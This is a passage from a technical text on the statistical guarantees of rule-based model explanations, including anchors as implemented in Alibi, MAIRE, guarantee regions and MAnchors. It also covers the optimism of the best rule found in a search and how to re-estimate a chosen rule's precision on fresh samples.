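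Suppose the program generates 50 applicants who meet the loan rule's conditions and the model approves 47 of them. With δ = 0.05, β is ln 20, or 3.00, so KL(0.94, q) can be at most 3.00/50 = 0.060. The divergence is 0.054 at q = 0.83 and 0.062 at q = 0.82, and it reaches the limit at q = 0.823, which is the lower bound. The Clopper-Pearson method gave 0.852 for the same counts, so the KL bound is more cautious than it needs to be here. When all n samples agree, the two methods give the same bound, δ^(1/n).

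A bandit needs a larger β because it compares many candidates and looks at the results repeatedly. The source code of Alibi, an explanation toolbox from Seldon, contains the constants. With K candidates in a round, and after t steps of the bandit, it sets

β = ln(405.5 × K × t^1.1 / δ) + ln ln(405.5 × K × t^1.1 / δ).

K and t allow for the number of candidates and the number of looks. With twelve candidates at the first step, β is 13.9 and the lower bound for 47 out of 50 drops to 0.621.

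### What δ covers

The bandit's bounds therefore hold for all the candidates within one round. The guarantee they support is only a comparison, however. It states that the selected candidates are close to the best ones available in that round, and the best ones available might have a precision of 70%. Whether a rule reaches τ depends on the acceptance check that follows, and Seldon's code uses a different threshold there:

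β = ln((1 + (B − 1) × m) / δ),

where m is the number of features. With a beam of 10 and twelve features, the multiplier is 109, which is roughly the number of candidates in a round. But the default beam size in this part of Alibi is 1, and then the multiplier is also 1. The check then treats the winner of a twelve-way contest as a rule that someone had fixed in advance.

| Bound | β | Lower bound for 47 of 50 |
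|---|---|---|
| Acceptance check, beam of 1 | 3.0 | 0.823 |
| Acceptance check, beam of 10, twelve features | 7.7 | 0.724 |
| Bandit, twelve candidates, first step | 13.9 | 0.621 |

Neither version of the acceptance check adjusts for the number of rounds. The 2018 pseudocode also uses the same δ in every round. If each round had at most a 5% chance of an error, the chance of at least one error in five rounds could be as high as 25%, so the method could guarantee only 75% confidence for the whole search. Dividing δ by the largest possible number of rounds would restore the 95% confidence, but each check would need more samples.

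Alibi also reuses data between rounds. When it adds a condition to a rule, it keeps the shorter rule's samples that meet the new condition, which saves queries to the model. But it selected the shorter rule partly because those samples turned out well, so the longer rule's initial confidence estimate is probably a little too high.

Choosing the final rule by coverage would be harmless if the lower bounds were simultaneous, meaning that they all held together with probability 1 − δ. The program could then pick any passing rule by any criterion. Without simultaneous bounds, preferring coverage makes the program more likely to return a rule whose precision is below τ. Broad rules tend to be less precise, so a rule that passes by luck will often be one of the broader ones. The program then discards every rule with lower coverage, including narrower rules that do reach τ. It does not test the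 chosen rule again, so the error goes unnoticed unless the analyst checks the rule on fresh samples.

The 2018 algorithm treats a rule's coverage, cov(A), as known. Alibi estimates it from 10,000 samples by default and reports the proportion without an interval. The missing interval would hardly matter for the loan rule, since a coverage of 2.5% would have a Wilson interval from about 2.2% to 2.8%. But a rule that only 10 of the 10,000 samples met would have an interval from 0.05% to 0.18%, which is wide enough to matter to someone who wants to know how many applicants the rule describes.

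### The lower bound that Alibi accepts

In the 2018 algorithm, a rule passes when its lower bound exceeds τ. Alibi asks for less. It has a tolerance parameter, epsilon_stop, with a default of 0.05, and accepts a rule when

estimate ≥ τ and lower bound > τ − epsilon_stop.

For τ = 0.95, the lower bound only has to exceed 0.90. An accepted rule therefore has an estimated precision of at least 95% but a certified precision of only 90%, and that certification has the gaps described above. A user who set the threshold to 0.95 and reads that the search succeeded could easily mistake 95% for the guaranteed precision.

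The tolerance reduces the number of samples needed to accept a rule. With β = 3.00, a rule whose observed precision stays at 97% needs about 80 samples to raise its lower bound to 0.90 and over 600 to raise it to 0.95. Without the tolerance, a rule whose true precision is exactly 0.95 might never settle on either side of τ.

The effect on individual rules is easy to calculate in a simple case. Take δ = 0.05, a beam of 1 and Alibi's default batches of 100, and suppose the check starts with 100 new samples. The rule passes at once if the model agrees on 97 or more. With 95 or 96 agreements, the program draws another 100 samples and accepts the rule if the total reaches 190. With 94 or fewer, it rejects the rule without sampling further, because it would continue only if the upper bound reached τ + epsilon_stop. That sum is 1.00 here, and the upper bound cannot get there once the model has disagreed.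 The binomial distribution then gives these chances of acceptance:

| True precision | Chance that the rule passes |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1% |
| 0.93 | 15% |
| 0.95 | 51% |
| 0.97 | 91% |

For a single rule at the certified level of 0.90, the error rate is well under the nominal 5%, because the KL bound's conservatism more than offsets the effect of the second look at the data. But a search that checks several such rules in several rounds would eliminate this margin. A rule with a true precision of 93%, below the user's threshold, passes about one time in seven.

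The check also wrongly rejects some rules, including about one in eleven of those with a true precision of 97%. Such a mistake doesn't make any reported figure false, but it may lead the program to add unnecessary conditions, so that the final rule covers fewer inputs.

### The simulated users of 2018

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their rules on three datasets: income, re-arrest after prison, and loans. They trained three models on each dataset, extracted an anchor for every instance in a validation set, and applied the anchors to a separate test set. A simulated user predicted f's output whenever an anchor's conditions held. The table gives average precision, with average coverage in brackets, both as percentages.

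| Dataset | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 95.6 (10.7) | 96.2 (9.7) | 95.6 (7.6) |
| Re-arrest | 95.8 (6.8) | 94.8 (4.8) | 93.4 (1.1) |
| Lending Club loans | 99.7 (28.6) | 99.3 (28.4) | 96.7 (16.6) |

Seven of the nine averages are above the 95% threshold, and the other two, both for re-arrest, are below it. LIME, an earlier method, explains a prediction by fitting a weighted sum of features around it. A simulated user who applied LIME's explanations to every test instance got between 65.7% and 81.0% right. The experiment gives good evidence that anchors were more dependable than LIME when users applied both without restriction.

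The averages in the table give much weaker evidence about the guarantee, because an average doesn't show how many rules fall short. If half the rules had a precision of 100% and the other half 92%, the average would be 96%, but half would miss the 95% threshold. An average below 95% doesn't show that the guarantee failed, either. With δ = 0.05, up to one search in twenty may return a rule below τ, and the guarantee doesn't limit how far below. If 95% of the rules had a precision of exactly 95% and the rest had 63%, the guarantee would hold and the average would be 93.4%, the lowest figure in the table.

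The test data also follow a different distribution from the one in the guarantee. The program estimates precision on inputs from D(z | A), which combine the rule's features with the rest of a random row. Precision on these invented applicants can differ from precision on real ones, as it can for surrogate trees. A rule can therefore reach τ under D but have a precision of 90% on test records, or miss τ under D but reach it on test records. Testing the guarantee would require running many searches, drawing new inputs from D(z | A) for each final rule, and counting how many rules have a precision below τ.

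### Boxes of numbers: MAIRE and guarantee regions

Anchors need discrete features, so a program has to divide continuous features such as income into bins before the search. A rule then can't use a threshold of $43,000 if the nearest bin boundary is $50,000. Two later methods search for the boundaries directly. Both describe a rule as a box, with a lower and an upper limit for every feature, but the claims about the rule's precision differ greatly between the two methods.

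Sharma, Reddy and colleagues (2020), in *MAIRE*, search for the box around x that covers the most records while its precision stays above a threshold P. Counting records gives no gradient, because moving a limit slightly usually changes no counts. They therefore replace the counts with smooth approximations and improve the box step by step with a gradient method. One of their theorems relates the approximate precision to the true one. With d attributes, if the approximation reaches P, then

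true precision ≥ P / (1 + (1/coverage) × 4d/(4d − 1)).

This guarantee is weak. One of Sharma and colleagues' example rules, for a dataset with 14 attributes, has a coverage of 0.35. With P = 0.95, the theorem guarantees a true precision of only 24%. The steps of the proof support a much smaller factor, 1/(4d − 1) instead of 4d/(4d − 1), which would raise the guarantee to about 90%. But the theorem also requires one constant in the approximation to be below 1/(2d), which is 0.036 for this dataset, and Sharma and colleagues set it to 0.4 in all their experiments. They describe the measured differences between approximate and true precision as not significant, but the mean squared difference on the same dataset was 0.32, which corresponds to a typical gap of 57 percentage points.

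The gap matters less than it might, because the program also counts the exact precision and uses it to decide when the box needs correcting. The more basic limit is that Sharma and colleagues define "true" precision as a proportion of the N records at hand, so for the loan rule it would be 47/50. The theorem covers only the error from smoothing the counts, not the error from having only 50 records or from choosing the best-looking box, and MAIRE has no counterpart to δ.

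*Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) does address both sampling and search. Its boxes mark where a simple surrogate agrees with the black-box model f. If the surrogate always predicts one class, the box is an if-then rule, and its "purity" is the rule's precision when inputs are spread uniformly over the box. The paper seeks the largest box whose purity is at least ρ with probability at least 1 − δ, and sets ρ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01.

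Their program samples points, finds a large box that contains no point of disagreement, and then tests that box on M new points drawn from inside it. The box passes only if the surrogate and the model agree on all M. After a failure, the program adds the new disagreements to its collection and proposes another box. A box with purity below ρ passes one such test with probability less than ρ^M, so the i-th test needs

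M = ln(δᵢ) / ln(ρ), rounded up,

where δᵢ is the error allowed in that test. The program sets δᵢ in proportion to 1/(i × ln²(i + 1)), scaled so that the sum over infinitely many tests is δ. The total chance of accepting any bad box is then at most δ, however many boxes the program tries.

This protection adds points slowly, because M grows only with the logarithm of 1/δᵢ. A single box fixed in advance would require 459 points, while under the schedule the first test requires about 510 and the hundredth about 1,340. The schedule doesn't depend on boxes, so an anchors program could also use it for its acceptance checks, as long as it drew new samples for each one.

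The test guarantees a box's purity but not its size, and its strictness reduces coverage. One disagreement is enough to reject a box, so Havasi and colleagues measured purities around 99.99% when they had asked for 99%, and the boxes are smaller than they could be. In a test problem with 30 features, the best box with a purity of 99% had about five billion times the volume of the largest one they found. With that many features, this means only that each side was about half as long as it could have been. They also proved that any method that reliably finds the largest box, or comes within a fixed factor of its size, needs a number of model evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of features, on the order of 155 million for 30 features in the worst case. Their own program averaged between 16,000 and 245,000 evaluations per box across five datasets with a linear surrogate.

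It also holds only for the uniform distribution. In the loan example, a box from 10 to 40 years in the same job would give applicants with 38 years as much weight as those with 11, although the lender sees far more applicants with 11. If the model's refusals were concentrated among people with 10 or 11 years, the box could have a purity of 99% but a noticeably lower precision among real applicants.

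### Reusing rules from earlier explanations

Computing anchors is slow when the model is slow. When Yu and colleagues used the method to explain how a version of the language model Llama 2 classified the sentiment of film reviews, each explanation took 513 seconds on average. Their method, MAnchors, reduced this to 59 seconds by starting from earlier results instead of the empty rule.

When MAnchors explains an input unlike any in its memory, it runs the ordinary search and stores an intermediate rule whose precision has reached about 0.8 and whose coverage is still high. When a similar input arrives, it retrieves that rule and replaces each condition with the closest feature of the new input. For example, a rule about the word "best" might become a rule about "nice". The program then adds conditions until the rule satisfies P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ for the new input. The method was 1.7 to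 2.1 times as fast as ordinary anchors on the other models and tasks that Yu and colleagues tried.

Reusing stored rules does not in itself weaken the precision guarantee. The memory holds inputs and rules but no counts of agreement, so an old rule only sets where the search starts. The evidence for the final rule comes from samples around the new input. Any weakness in the ordinary acceptance check still applies.

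Reusing rules from memory does more harm to coverage. Every rule the program considers must include the conditions it took from memory, even if the new input doesn't need them, so the program can maximise coverage only among rules that extend the reused one. In the Llama experiment, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, and the average number of conditions rose from 4.3 to 5.4. Yu and colleagues attribute the loss to stored inputs that were not similar enough, and suggest a stricter similarity threshold, though the memory would then take longer to become useful.

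The choice of δ can make the guarantee weaker than the formula suggests. Yu and colleagues ran their experiments with δ = 0.6, which they describe as the default of the anchors method, although Ribeiro and colleagues reported 0.05. At δ = 0.6, the condition requires only a 40% probability that the rule's precision meets the threshold. Ten agreements in a row are enough to put the KL lower bound above 0.95, compared with 59 at δ = 0.05. For 47 agreements out of 50, raising δ from 0.05 to 0.6 raises the bound from 0.823 to 0.900. Yu and colleagues found that MAnchors and ordinary anchors have almost the same precision, but they used this lenient setting for both methods.

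The other detail is in the last lines of the pseudocode, where the loop tests the candidate with the highest precision and stops when it passes. The program then returns the candidate with the highest coverage from the same round, which may be a different rule. The formal definition requires the returned rule to meet the precision condition as well, but the printed steps don't check this, so a program that followed them literally could return a rule that hasn't passed the test.

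## Why the best rule of a search looks better than it is

Most rule-extraction programs score all their candidate rules on the same records and report the best rule's score as its precision. That score tends to be too high, by an amount that depends on how many candidates were scored, how many records each one covered, and how far apart their true precisions were.

### Lucky errors and the maximum

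Suppose a program compares K candidate rules. Write q_i for the true precision of rule i and q̂_i for the proportion that the program counts in its sample. Then

q̂_i = q_i + e_i,

where e_i is the sampling error. For any rule fixed in advance, e_i averages zero over repeated samples.

The program keeps the rule with the highest q̂, which we can label s. Let b be the rule with the highest true precision. Rule b is the same whatever the sample, while s can change from one sample to the next. Since s has the top score, q̂_s is at least as large as q̂_b in every sample, and averaging over samples gives

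E(q̂_s) ≥ E(q̂_b) = q_b ≥ E(q_s).

The last inequality holds because no rule is truly more precise than b. The optimism, E(q̂_s − q_s), equals E(e_s), the average error of whichever rule the program picks, so it can't be negative. It is zero only when b always has the top score and the program always picks b or an equally good rule.

Choosing the better of just two candidate rules is enough to visibly inflate measured precision. If both rules have a true precision of 80% and each covers a separate set of 50 records, each rule's measured precision averages 80%, but the higher of the two averages 83.2%.

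The derivation doesn't depend on what q stands for, so it also applies to rule accuracy, and to coverage when a program picks the rule that seems to cover the most. Ranking rules by a smoothed score or a lower bound doesn't remove the excess, because a lucky run of agreements raises those scores too.

In *Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It* (2006), Možina, Demšar and colleagues credit the general explanation to Jensen and Cohen, who in 2000 attributed several faults of learning programs to the many comparisons the programs make as they search. Obregon calls the same effect the "winner's curse", and his RCProb method smooths the probabilities it uses during its search partly because of it.

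### A thousand rules with a true precision of 80%

Suppose the program that found the loan rule had 1,000 independent candidates, each with a support of 50 and a true precision of exactly 80%. No candidate is better than any other, so the search has nothing to find. For a single one of these rules, the chance that the model approves 47 or more of the 50 applicants is

Σ_{i=47}^{50} C(50, i) × 0.8^i × 0.2^(50 − i) = 0.0057.

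The chance that none of the 1,000 rules reaches 94% precision in a sample is (1 − 0.0057)^1000, or about 0.3%, so the program can report such a rule in about 99.7% of samples. If the analyst then applies the one-sided 95% bound that was valid for the credit officer's rule, 47 out of 50 gives a lower bound of 0.852, which is five points above the true precision of every rule in the search.

The table shows how the result changes with the number of candidates.

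| Independent candidates | Chance that at least one scores 47 or more | Average score of the best | Chance that the best rule's 95% lower bound exceeds 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 80.0% | 5% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 88.3% | 39% |
| 100 | 43% | 92.8% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 95.8% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 98.0% | over 99.9% |

With only ten candidates, the ordinary bound fails 39% of the time instead of 5%. With 1,000 candidates, the best rule scores 48 or more in about 72% of samples, so 47 out of 50 is below the typical best score for a search that has found nothing. An analyst would have to allow for the number of candidates, for example with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among them all.

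Optimism grows slowly as the search tries more candidates. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 4.5 points to the best score, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about 2. Optimism shrinks when each rule covers more records. If each of the 1,000 rules covered 500 records instead of 50, the best score would exceed 80% by five to six points instead of almost sixteen. With 5,000 records each, the excess would be under two points.

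Real candidates differ in precision, but a search can easily miss a better one. Suppose one of the 1,000 rules has a true precision of 90% and the rest still have 80%. If the program breaks ties at random, it picks the better rule in only about 8% of samples. The winner's score averages about 96% and its true precision about 81%, so the optimism is about 15 points. About 6 of those points are the gap between the winner's score and 90%, the best precision available. The other 9 arise because the program usually picks an 80% rule that scored well by chance.

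The assumption of independence is roughly right for rules that each cover a random set of applications, even though the rules share one table of 2,000. Two such rules covering 50 applications each would have only one or two in common. Rules that test similar things overlap much more, so the assumption fits them less well.

### What counts as a candidate

To judge how much a search has inflated a rule's figures, an analyst needs to know how many rules the search could choose from. Few programs print that number, and it is often larger than people expect. Suppose the lender's form has twelve numeric fields, and the program allows conditions "above" or "below" any of nine thresholds for each field. That gives 18 conditions per field and 216 rules with a single condition. The 66 pairs of fields, each with 18 × 18 combinations of conditions, add 21,384 rules with two conditions. Allowing a third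 condition adds 1,283,040 more. If the program instead put a threshold between every two neighbouring values in the data, a single field could have almost 2,000 thresholds.

Most programs score only some of these rules. A greedy search that keeps one rule per round scores 216 rules in the first round and 198 in the second, for a total of 414. A beam search that keeps five rules per round scores up to 1,206. Both counts somewhat understate the opportunity for luck. On a different sample, the greedy search might have kept a different rule in the first round and then scored a different 198 extensions. The rule it kept was also selected partly because of lucky records, and its extensions cover many of the same records. The greedy search therefore has more opportunity for luck than a search through 414 rules fixed in advance, but less than an exhaustive search through all 21,600 rules with one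 or two conditions.

Možina and colleagues likewise note that the number of rules a search covers needn't equal the number it explicitly evaluates. Pruning is the clearest example. Some programs skip whole families of rules after proving that none can beat the best rule found so far. Such a program returns the same rule as an exhaustive search, with the same score inflated by the same amount, even if it evaluated only a small fraction of the rules.

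Discarded runs are also part of the search. An analyst might run the program with three beam sizes, drop a field that produced awkward rules, change the bins for income, and report the best-looking rule from the last run. Every rule that could have been chosen in the earlier runs was also a candidate, but the last run's log would not list those rules, and a reader of the final report could not reconstruct them.

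Some rules do little or nothing to inflate the best rule's score, however many there are. If a program excludes every rule that covers fewer than 20 records, regardless of what the model predicts for those records, the excluded rules have no effect because they are never considered. Rules with a very low true precision are considered but have almost no chance of scoring highest. Suppose one candidate has a true precision of 95% and 999 others have 50%, all with a support of 50. The best of the 999 would score about 73% on average, and the 95% rule would almost never score that low. The search would therefore choose the 95% rule in almost every sample, and its score would be almost unbiased. A long list of candidates does not prove that a figure is inflated, because inflation depends on how many candidates are close enough in true precision for luck to decide which scores highest.

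### Overlapping rules and features with many thresholds

Similar candidates add less optimism than independent ones. A rule for people with at least ten years in the same job covers nearly the same applicants as a rule for those with at least ten and a half. A sample that inflates one rule's score usually inflates the other's, so the second rule adds little to the chance of an inflated best score. A search over 1,000 copies of one rule would produce no optimism. If the 1,000 candidates formed ten independent groups of 100 identical rules, the best score would be 88.3%, the same as for ten candidates, and the optimism would be 8.3 points instead of 15.8.

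A search unfairly favours fields that supply more conditions. A yes-or-no field such as home ownership supplies two conditions, while a numeric field with nine thresholds supplies 18. If none of the 20 conditions had any connection to the model's predictions, and each had an equal chance of the highest score, the top condition would come from the numeric field 90% of the time. The overlap between neighbouring thresholds reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

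Someone who reads the winning rule may then conclude that the model relies on income rather than home ownership, when income only had more chances to look relevant. This error affects the content of the explanation as well as its figures. An analyst can partly guard against it by giving every field the same number of thresholds, or by comparing each field's best score with its best score after shuffling the model's predictions among the records.

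### When a wider search finds worse rules

A wider search can make the winning rule itself worse, as well as making its figure too optimistic. In *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995) found that more extensive search for rules led to less accurate predictions on many of the real-world problems they studied.

Suppose a search over single conditions finds a rule with a support of 200 and a true precision of 95%. A wider search adds 1,000 longer rules, each with a support of 5 and a true precision of 60%. Each longer rule has a 7.8% chance (0.6⁵) of agreeing with the model on all 5 of its records, so about 78 of them will. The 95% rule almost never agrees with the model on all 200 of its records, so a program that ranks rules by raw precision will replace it with a 60% rule and report a precision of 100%.

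Quinlan and Cameron-Jones proposed layered search as a compromise. It starts greedily and widens the search step by step until it meets a stopping criterion. Layered search often gave more accurate results than either a greedy search or a moderately wide beam search.

Later experiments showed that the harm depends on how the program scores its candidates. Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Over-Searching Phenomenon in Inductive Rule Learning*, pointed out that the 1995 work used only one scoring formula and no truly exhaustive search. They tested nine formulas on 22 datasets, using increasingly large beams and then an exhaustive search. Widening the search made programs more accurate when they scored rules by raw precision or the odds ratio, but less accurate when they used more complex formulas, including the m-estimate with the value of m that Janssen and Fürnkranz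 had tuned.

Their experiment with one rule per class and a default class is closest to extracting a few rules. When rules were scored by raw precision, accuracy rose from 64.7% with a greedy search to 68.6% with an exhaustive one, and the average number of conditions rose from 6.8 to 9.6. This gain does not make raw precision a good score, because the formulas that gained from wider search were typically those that did badly in a greedy search and so had more room to improve. One of the complex formulas lost accuracy with wider search but stayed above 80%, still ahead of the odds ratio, which improved but stayed below 79%.

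Janssen and Fürnkranz conclude that the usual formulas mix a measure of how well a rule predicts with a guess about whether more conditions could improve it. A greedy search needs both, but an exhaustive search needs only the measure.

These studies measured the resulting classifiers' accuracy against true labels but did not compare each rule's reported precision with its true precision. A more accurate classifier can still contain rules whose reported precision is inflated. Adding candidates can raise but not lower the best observed score, while the selected rule's true precision can move in either direction. For example, an exhaustive search might raise the selected rule's true precision from 80% to 85% and its reported precision from 90% to 99%. The rule would be better, but its reported precision would be too high by 14 percentage points instead of 10.

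### Why a model without noise does not solve the problem

Much of this work concerns data in which two identical applicants may have different outcomes. A black-box model usually gives the same output for the same input, so its outputs don't have this noise. Someone might therefore object that a rule extracted from them can't fit noise and that the rule's score must be accurate.

The objection leaves out the random choice of inputs. Suppose a model f takes one number x between 0 and 1 and predicts class 1 exactly when x > 0.30. An analyst who doesn't know this draws 99 inputs uniformly and labels them with f. The analyst then finds T, the largest sampled input that f labels as class 0, and writes the rule "if x > T, the model predicts 1".

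Every sampled input above T has the label 1, so the rule's observed precision is 100%. But T lies slightly below 0.30, and the model predicts 0 for inputs between T and 0.30. The rule's true precision is

0.70 / (1 − T).

If T is 0.29, the true precision is 0.70/0.71, or 98.6%. The chance that no sampled input falls within a distance g below 0.30 is (1 − g)^99, so T is on average almost exactly 0.01 below 0.30. Averaged over all possible samples, the true precision is about 98.6%, so the optimism is 1.4 points, even though neither the model nor the labels contain any noise.

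The excess is small here because the candidates are all thresholds on one number, and each rule covers everything that a stricter rule covers. The ordinary lower bound still holds. With about 69 covered inputs and no disagreements, the bound is roughly 0.957, and the true precision falls below it in only about one sample in twenty, which is the intended rate. In a search through many fields and combinations of conditions, the rules need not overlap in this way, and the bound can fail as badly as it did with 1,000 independent rules.

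That example did not depend on noise either. Suppose f approves applicants by income and existing debt, and a rule mentions only employment and loan size. Covered applicants differ in income and debt, so f approves some and declines others. The number of approvals in a sample of n covered applicants varies because different samples contain different applicants. The variance of the observed precision is q(1 − q)/n, the same as for a noisy label that agrees with the rule with probability q.

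Sampling error disappears in two cases. If a rule's true precision is exactly 100%, the model's decision matches the rule in every case the rule covers, so the observed precision is also 100%. A score is also exact if the sample contains the whole reference distribution. If the lender wants to describe only the model's decisions on these 2,000 past applications, the loan rule's 94% is exact, however many rules the program tried. The figure becomes optimistic when someone uses it to describe future applicants or applicants in general.

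Synthetic inputs do not avoid the problem, because the program draws them at random too, though larger samples of them reduce it.

### A simulation with known probabilities

With real records, nobody knows a rule's true precision or accuracy, so optimism is hard to observe directly. Možina and colleagues avoided this problem by constructing 300 artificial datasets in which they knew the true probability for every possible rule. Each dataset had ten yes-or-no attributes, five of them unrelated to the class. They assigned a random probability of the positive class to each combination of values of the other five. They then created one example for each of the 1,024 combinations of all ten attributes and drew its class at random with the assigned probability.

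They learned a single rule from each dataset with a beam search like that of CN2, keeping five rules per round and scoring them by the raw proportion of positive examples. The search always found a rule that covered only positive examples, so the estimated probability was 1.0 every time. The true probabilities of these rules ranged from about 0.5 to 1.0 and averaged 0.68, so the estimates were too high by an average of 32 percentage points.

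The rank correlation between the estimated and true probabilities was 0.00. All 300 rules had identical reported figures, which therefore did not distinguish the good rules from those that were little better than a coin toss. Subtracting 32 points from every estimate would have corrected the average, but the estimates would still have been identical.

The search always succeeded because there are so many possible rules. Each attribute can appear in a rule as "yes", as "no", or not at all, which gives 3¹⁰ − 1, or 59,048, rules with at least one condition. Of these, 15,360 have seven conditions, and each of those covers eight examples. If every example had an even chance of being positive, all eight would be positive with probability 1/256, so about 60 of the 15,360 rules would look perfect by chance. The beam search doesn't examine all of them, but it moves toward small groups with many positives,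 where perfect scores by chance are most common.

Možina and colleagues also tested 25 real datasets. They learned rules from one half of each dataset and estimated each rule's true probability from the other half. The mean squared error of the raw proportions was 0.42 for a German credit dataset and 0.48 for the Pima diabetes data. An error of 0.42 corresponds to a typical gap of 65 percentage points, but part of that gap comes from error in the test estimates. When a rule covers only one test record, its test proportion is either 0 or 1, which may be far from its true probability. These errors show that the raw proportions were unreliable, but they overstate how optimistic those proportions were.

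Two of the datasets had almost no error, 0.00 for mushrooms and 0.01 for passengers on the Titanic. A few attributes, such as odour, separate edible from poisonous mushrooms almost perfectly, so the search can find rules that really are close to 100% accurate. The Titanic data have only three attributes, so there are few candidate rules, and the half used for learning still has about 1,100 records. Optimism should be small under these conditions, and the low errors are consistent with that, but Možina and colleagues did not vary the conditions separately on the real data.

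All these experiments used class labels, so they concern what the loan example calls rule accuracy, not precision. The mechanism also applies to a model's outputs, but the figure of 32 points may not. The artificial datasets contained every possible combination of the ten attributes exactly once, and the errors came entirely from the random labels. If the labels had come from a deterministic model that read only those attributes, the 1,024 examples would have covered all possible inputs, and every rule's precision would have been exact.

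The result carries over in full only if the model uses information that the rules leave out. If each of the 1,024 rows described an applicant whose income was available to the model but not to the rules, the model's decisions would vary within each combination of attributes in the same way as the random labels did. Rule scores computed from a sample of applicants would then be just as optimistic. Many models lie between these cases. They give the same answer across large regions of inputs, so some rules with perfect scores really are perfect, while others only appear so because the sample contained none of their exceptions.

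## Re-estimating a chosen rule on fresh inputs

An analyst can remove a rule's optimism by measuring the rule again on inputs that the search never used. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the rule. Its conditions, its class, the reference distribution and the version of f may not change from here on.
2. Draw a fresh sample from the reference distribution, of a size fixed beforehand.
3. Query f on the inputs that meet the conditions.
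4. Report the share that gets the rule's class, with an ordinary binomial interval.

Suppose a program found the loan rule by searching the lender's 2,000 applications, where the model approved 47 of the 50 applications the rule covered, or 94%. The lender then collects 4,000 new applications. The rule covers 100 of them, and the model approves 82 of those. The new estimate is 82%, with a Wilson interval from 73.3% to 88.3%. It should exclude the original sample, because pooling the two would give 129 out of 150, or 86%, and restore a third of the optimism.

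The interval is valid regardless of how many candidates the program searched, how it scored them or which runs the analyst discarded. Once the search has ended, the rule is as fixed as one that the credit officer wrote in advance, so a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval computed from the fresh inputs contains the rule's true precision with probability at least 95%. This holds for every rule that the search could have returned, so it also holds on average over them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give the same reason for the standard practice of testing a predictor on a holdout set, which is data kept out of training.

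The guarantee no longer holds if the analyst uses the fresh sample to adjust the rule or to decide when to stop sampling. An analyst who raises the loan limit from $5,000 to $6,000 because the rule does better on the fresh sample has used that sample to choose a new rule. If an analyst draws ten inputs at a time until the lower bound passes 90%, the bound is more likely to pass by luck than if it were checked only once.

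With access to f, the lender can label new applications by running f on them. Precision depends only on the model's decisions, so the lender can re-estimate it on last month's applications, though these may be scarce. To re-estimate rule accuracy, the lender would have to wait until the new borrowers repaid or defaulted, which could take years.

### How many inputs the check needs

For a 95% interval with a margin of m on each side, the approximate number of covered inputs is

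n = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / m².

At a precision of 0.80 and a margin of two percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0004, or about 1,540 inputs that the rule covers. The loan rule covers 2.5% of applications, so the lender would need about 61,500 new applications to find that many.

| 95% margin at precision 0.80 | Covered inputs | Real inputs at 2.5% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 2,500 |
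| ±5 points | 246 | 9,800 |
| ±2 points | 1,540 | 61,500 |
| ±1 point | 6,150 | 246,000 |

Planning with the search's own figures makes the sample too small. At a precision of 0.94, the formula gives a sample size of only 542 covered inputs. If the true precision is 0.80, that sample gives a margin of ±3.4 points instead of ±2. The 2.5% coverage is also an estimate. If the true coverage is 1.9%, the lower end of its interval, the lender would need about 81,000 applications.

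Almost all of this work is in collecting applications. Checking the rule's conditions doesn't require the model, so only the 1,540 covered applications need a query. But if the lender's 2,000 past applications are one year's business, collecting 61,500 would take almost 31 years.

The lender could instead generate 1,540 synthetic applicants who meet the rule's conditions of long employment and a small loan. That might take minutes, but it would measure precision only among generated applicants, who may not resemble real ones. It also couldn't measure coverage, because every generated applicant meets the conditions by design. The 61,500 real applications would also give coverage to within about 0.12 percentage points.

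Synthetic inputs can also depend on the records that the search used. A common kind of generator makes small random changes to existing records. If it starts from the 50 covered applications that made the rule look good, and the changes rarely alter the model's decision, then 1,540 near-copies of those applications will again give a precision of about 94%, now with a very narrow interval. The interval is correct for the population that the generator samples from, but that population is based on the same lucky sample. The lender can avoid this by basing the generator on records that the search did not use.

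### Confirming several rules and choosing again

A search often returns several rules, and one fresh sample can be used to check them all. If the analyst checks ten rules with separate 95% intervals, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value can be as high as 50%, or 40% if the errors are independent. Giving each interval an error rate of 0.5% reduces that chance to at most 5%, but a two-point margin then requires about 3,150 covered inputs per rule instead of 1,540. The correction depends on the number of rules checked, not on the thousands that the search discarded.

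These simultaneous intervals also allow the analyst to choose among the ten afterwards. With ordinary intervals, choosing a rule after the check is a second search. Suppose five rules each have a true precision of 80% and each covers 100 fresh inputs. The best of the five fresh scores will exceed 80% by about 4.6 points on average. This overestimate is smaller than in the first search because there are only five candidates, but describing the winning figure as "confirmed on fresh data" would hide it. An analyst who can query the model can check the winner once more on a new sample.

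### Using one holdout many times

When real records are scarce, analysts tend to reuse the same holdout. Dwork and colleagues showed how misleading this can be in an experiment with no signal. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss. Their simulated analyst used the holdout only for a seemingly cautious check, keeping attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and passed a threshold in both. The 500 with the highest training correlations then voted on the label. This classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

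Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program through which the analyst queries the holdout. The analyst submits a function with values between 0 and 1, and the program compares its average on the training set with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise it returns the holdout average plus random noise and deducts one from a budget. The number of functions submitted can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted ones grows more slowly than the square of that size.

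Thresholdout is poorly suited to rules with low coverage. The natural function to submit equals 1 when an input meets the rule's conditions and the model gives the rule's class, and 0 otherwise. Its average is coverage times precision, which is 0.0235 for the loan rule. Precision is that average divided by the coverage of 0.025, so an error of 0.01 in the average becomes an error of 40 percentage points in precision.

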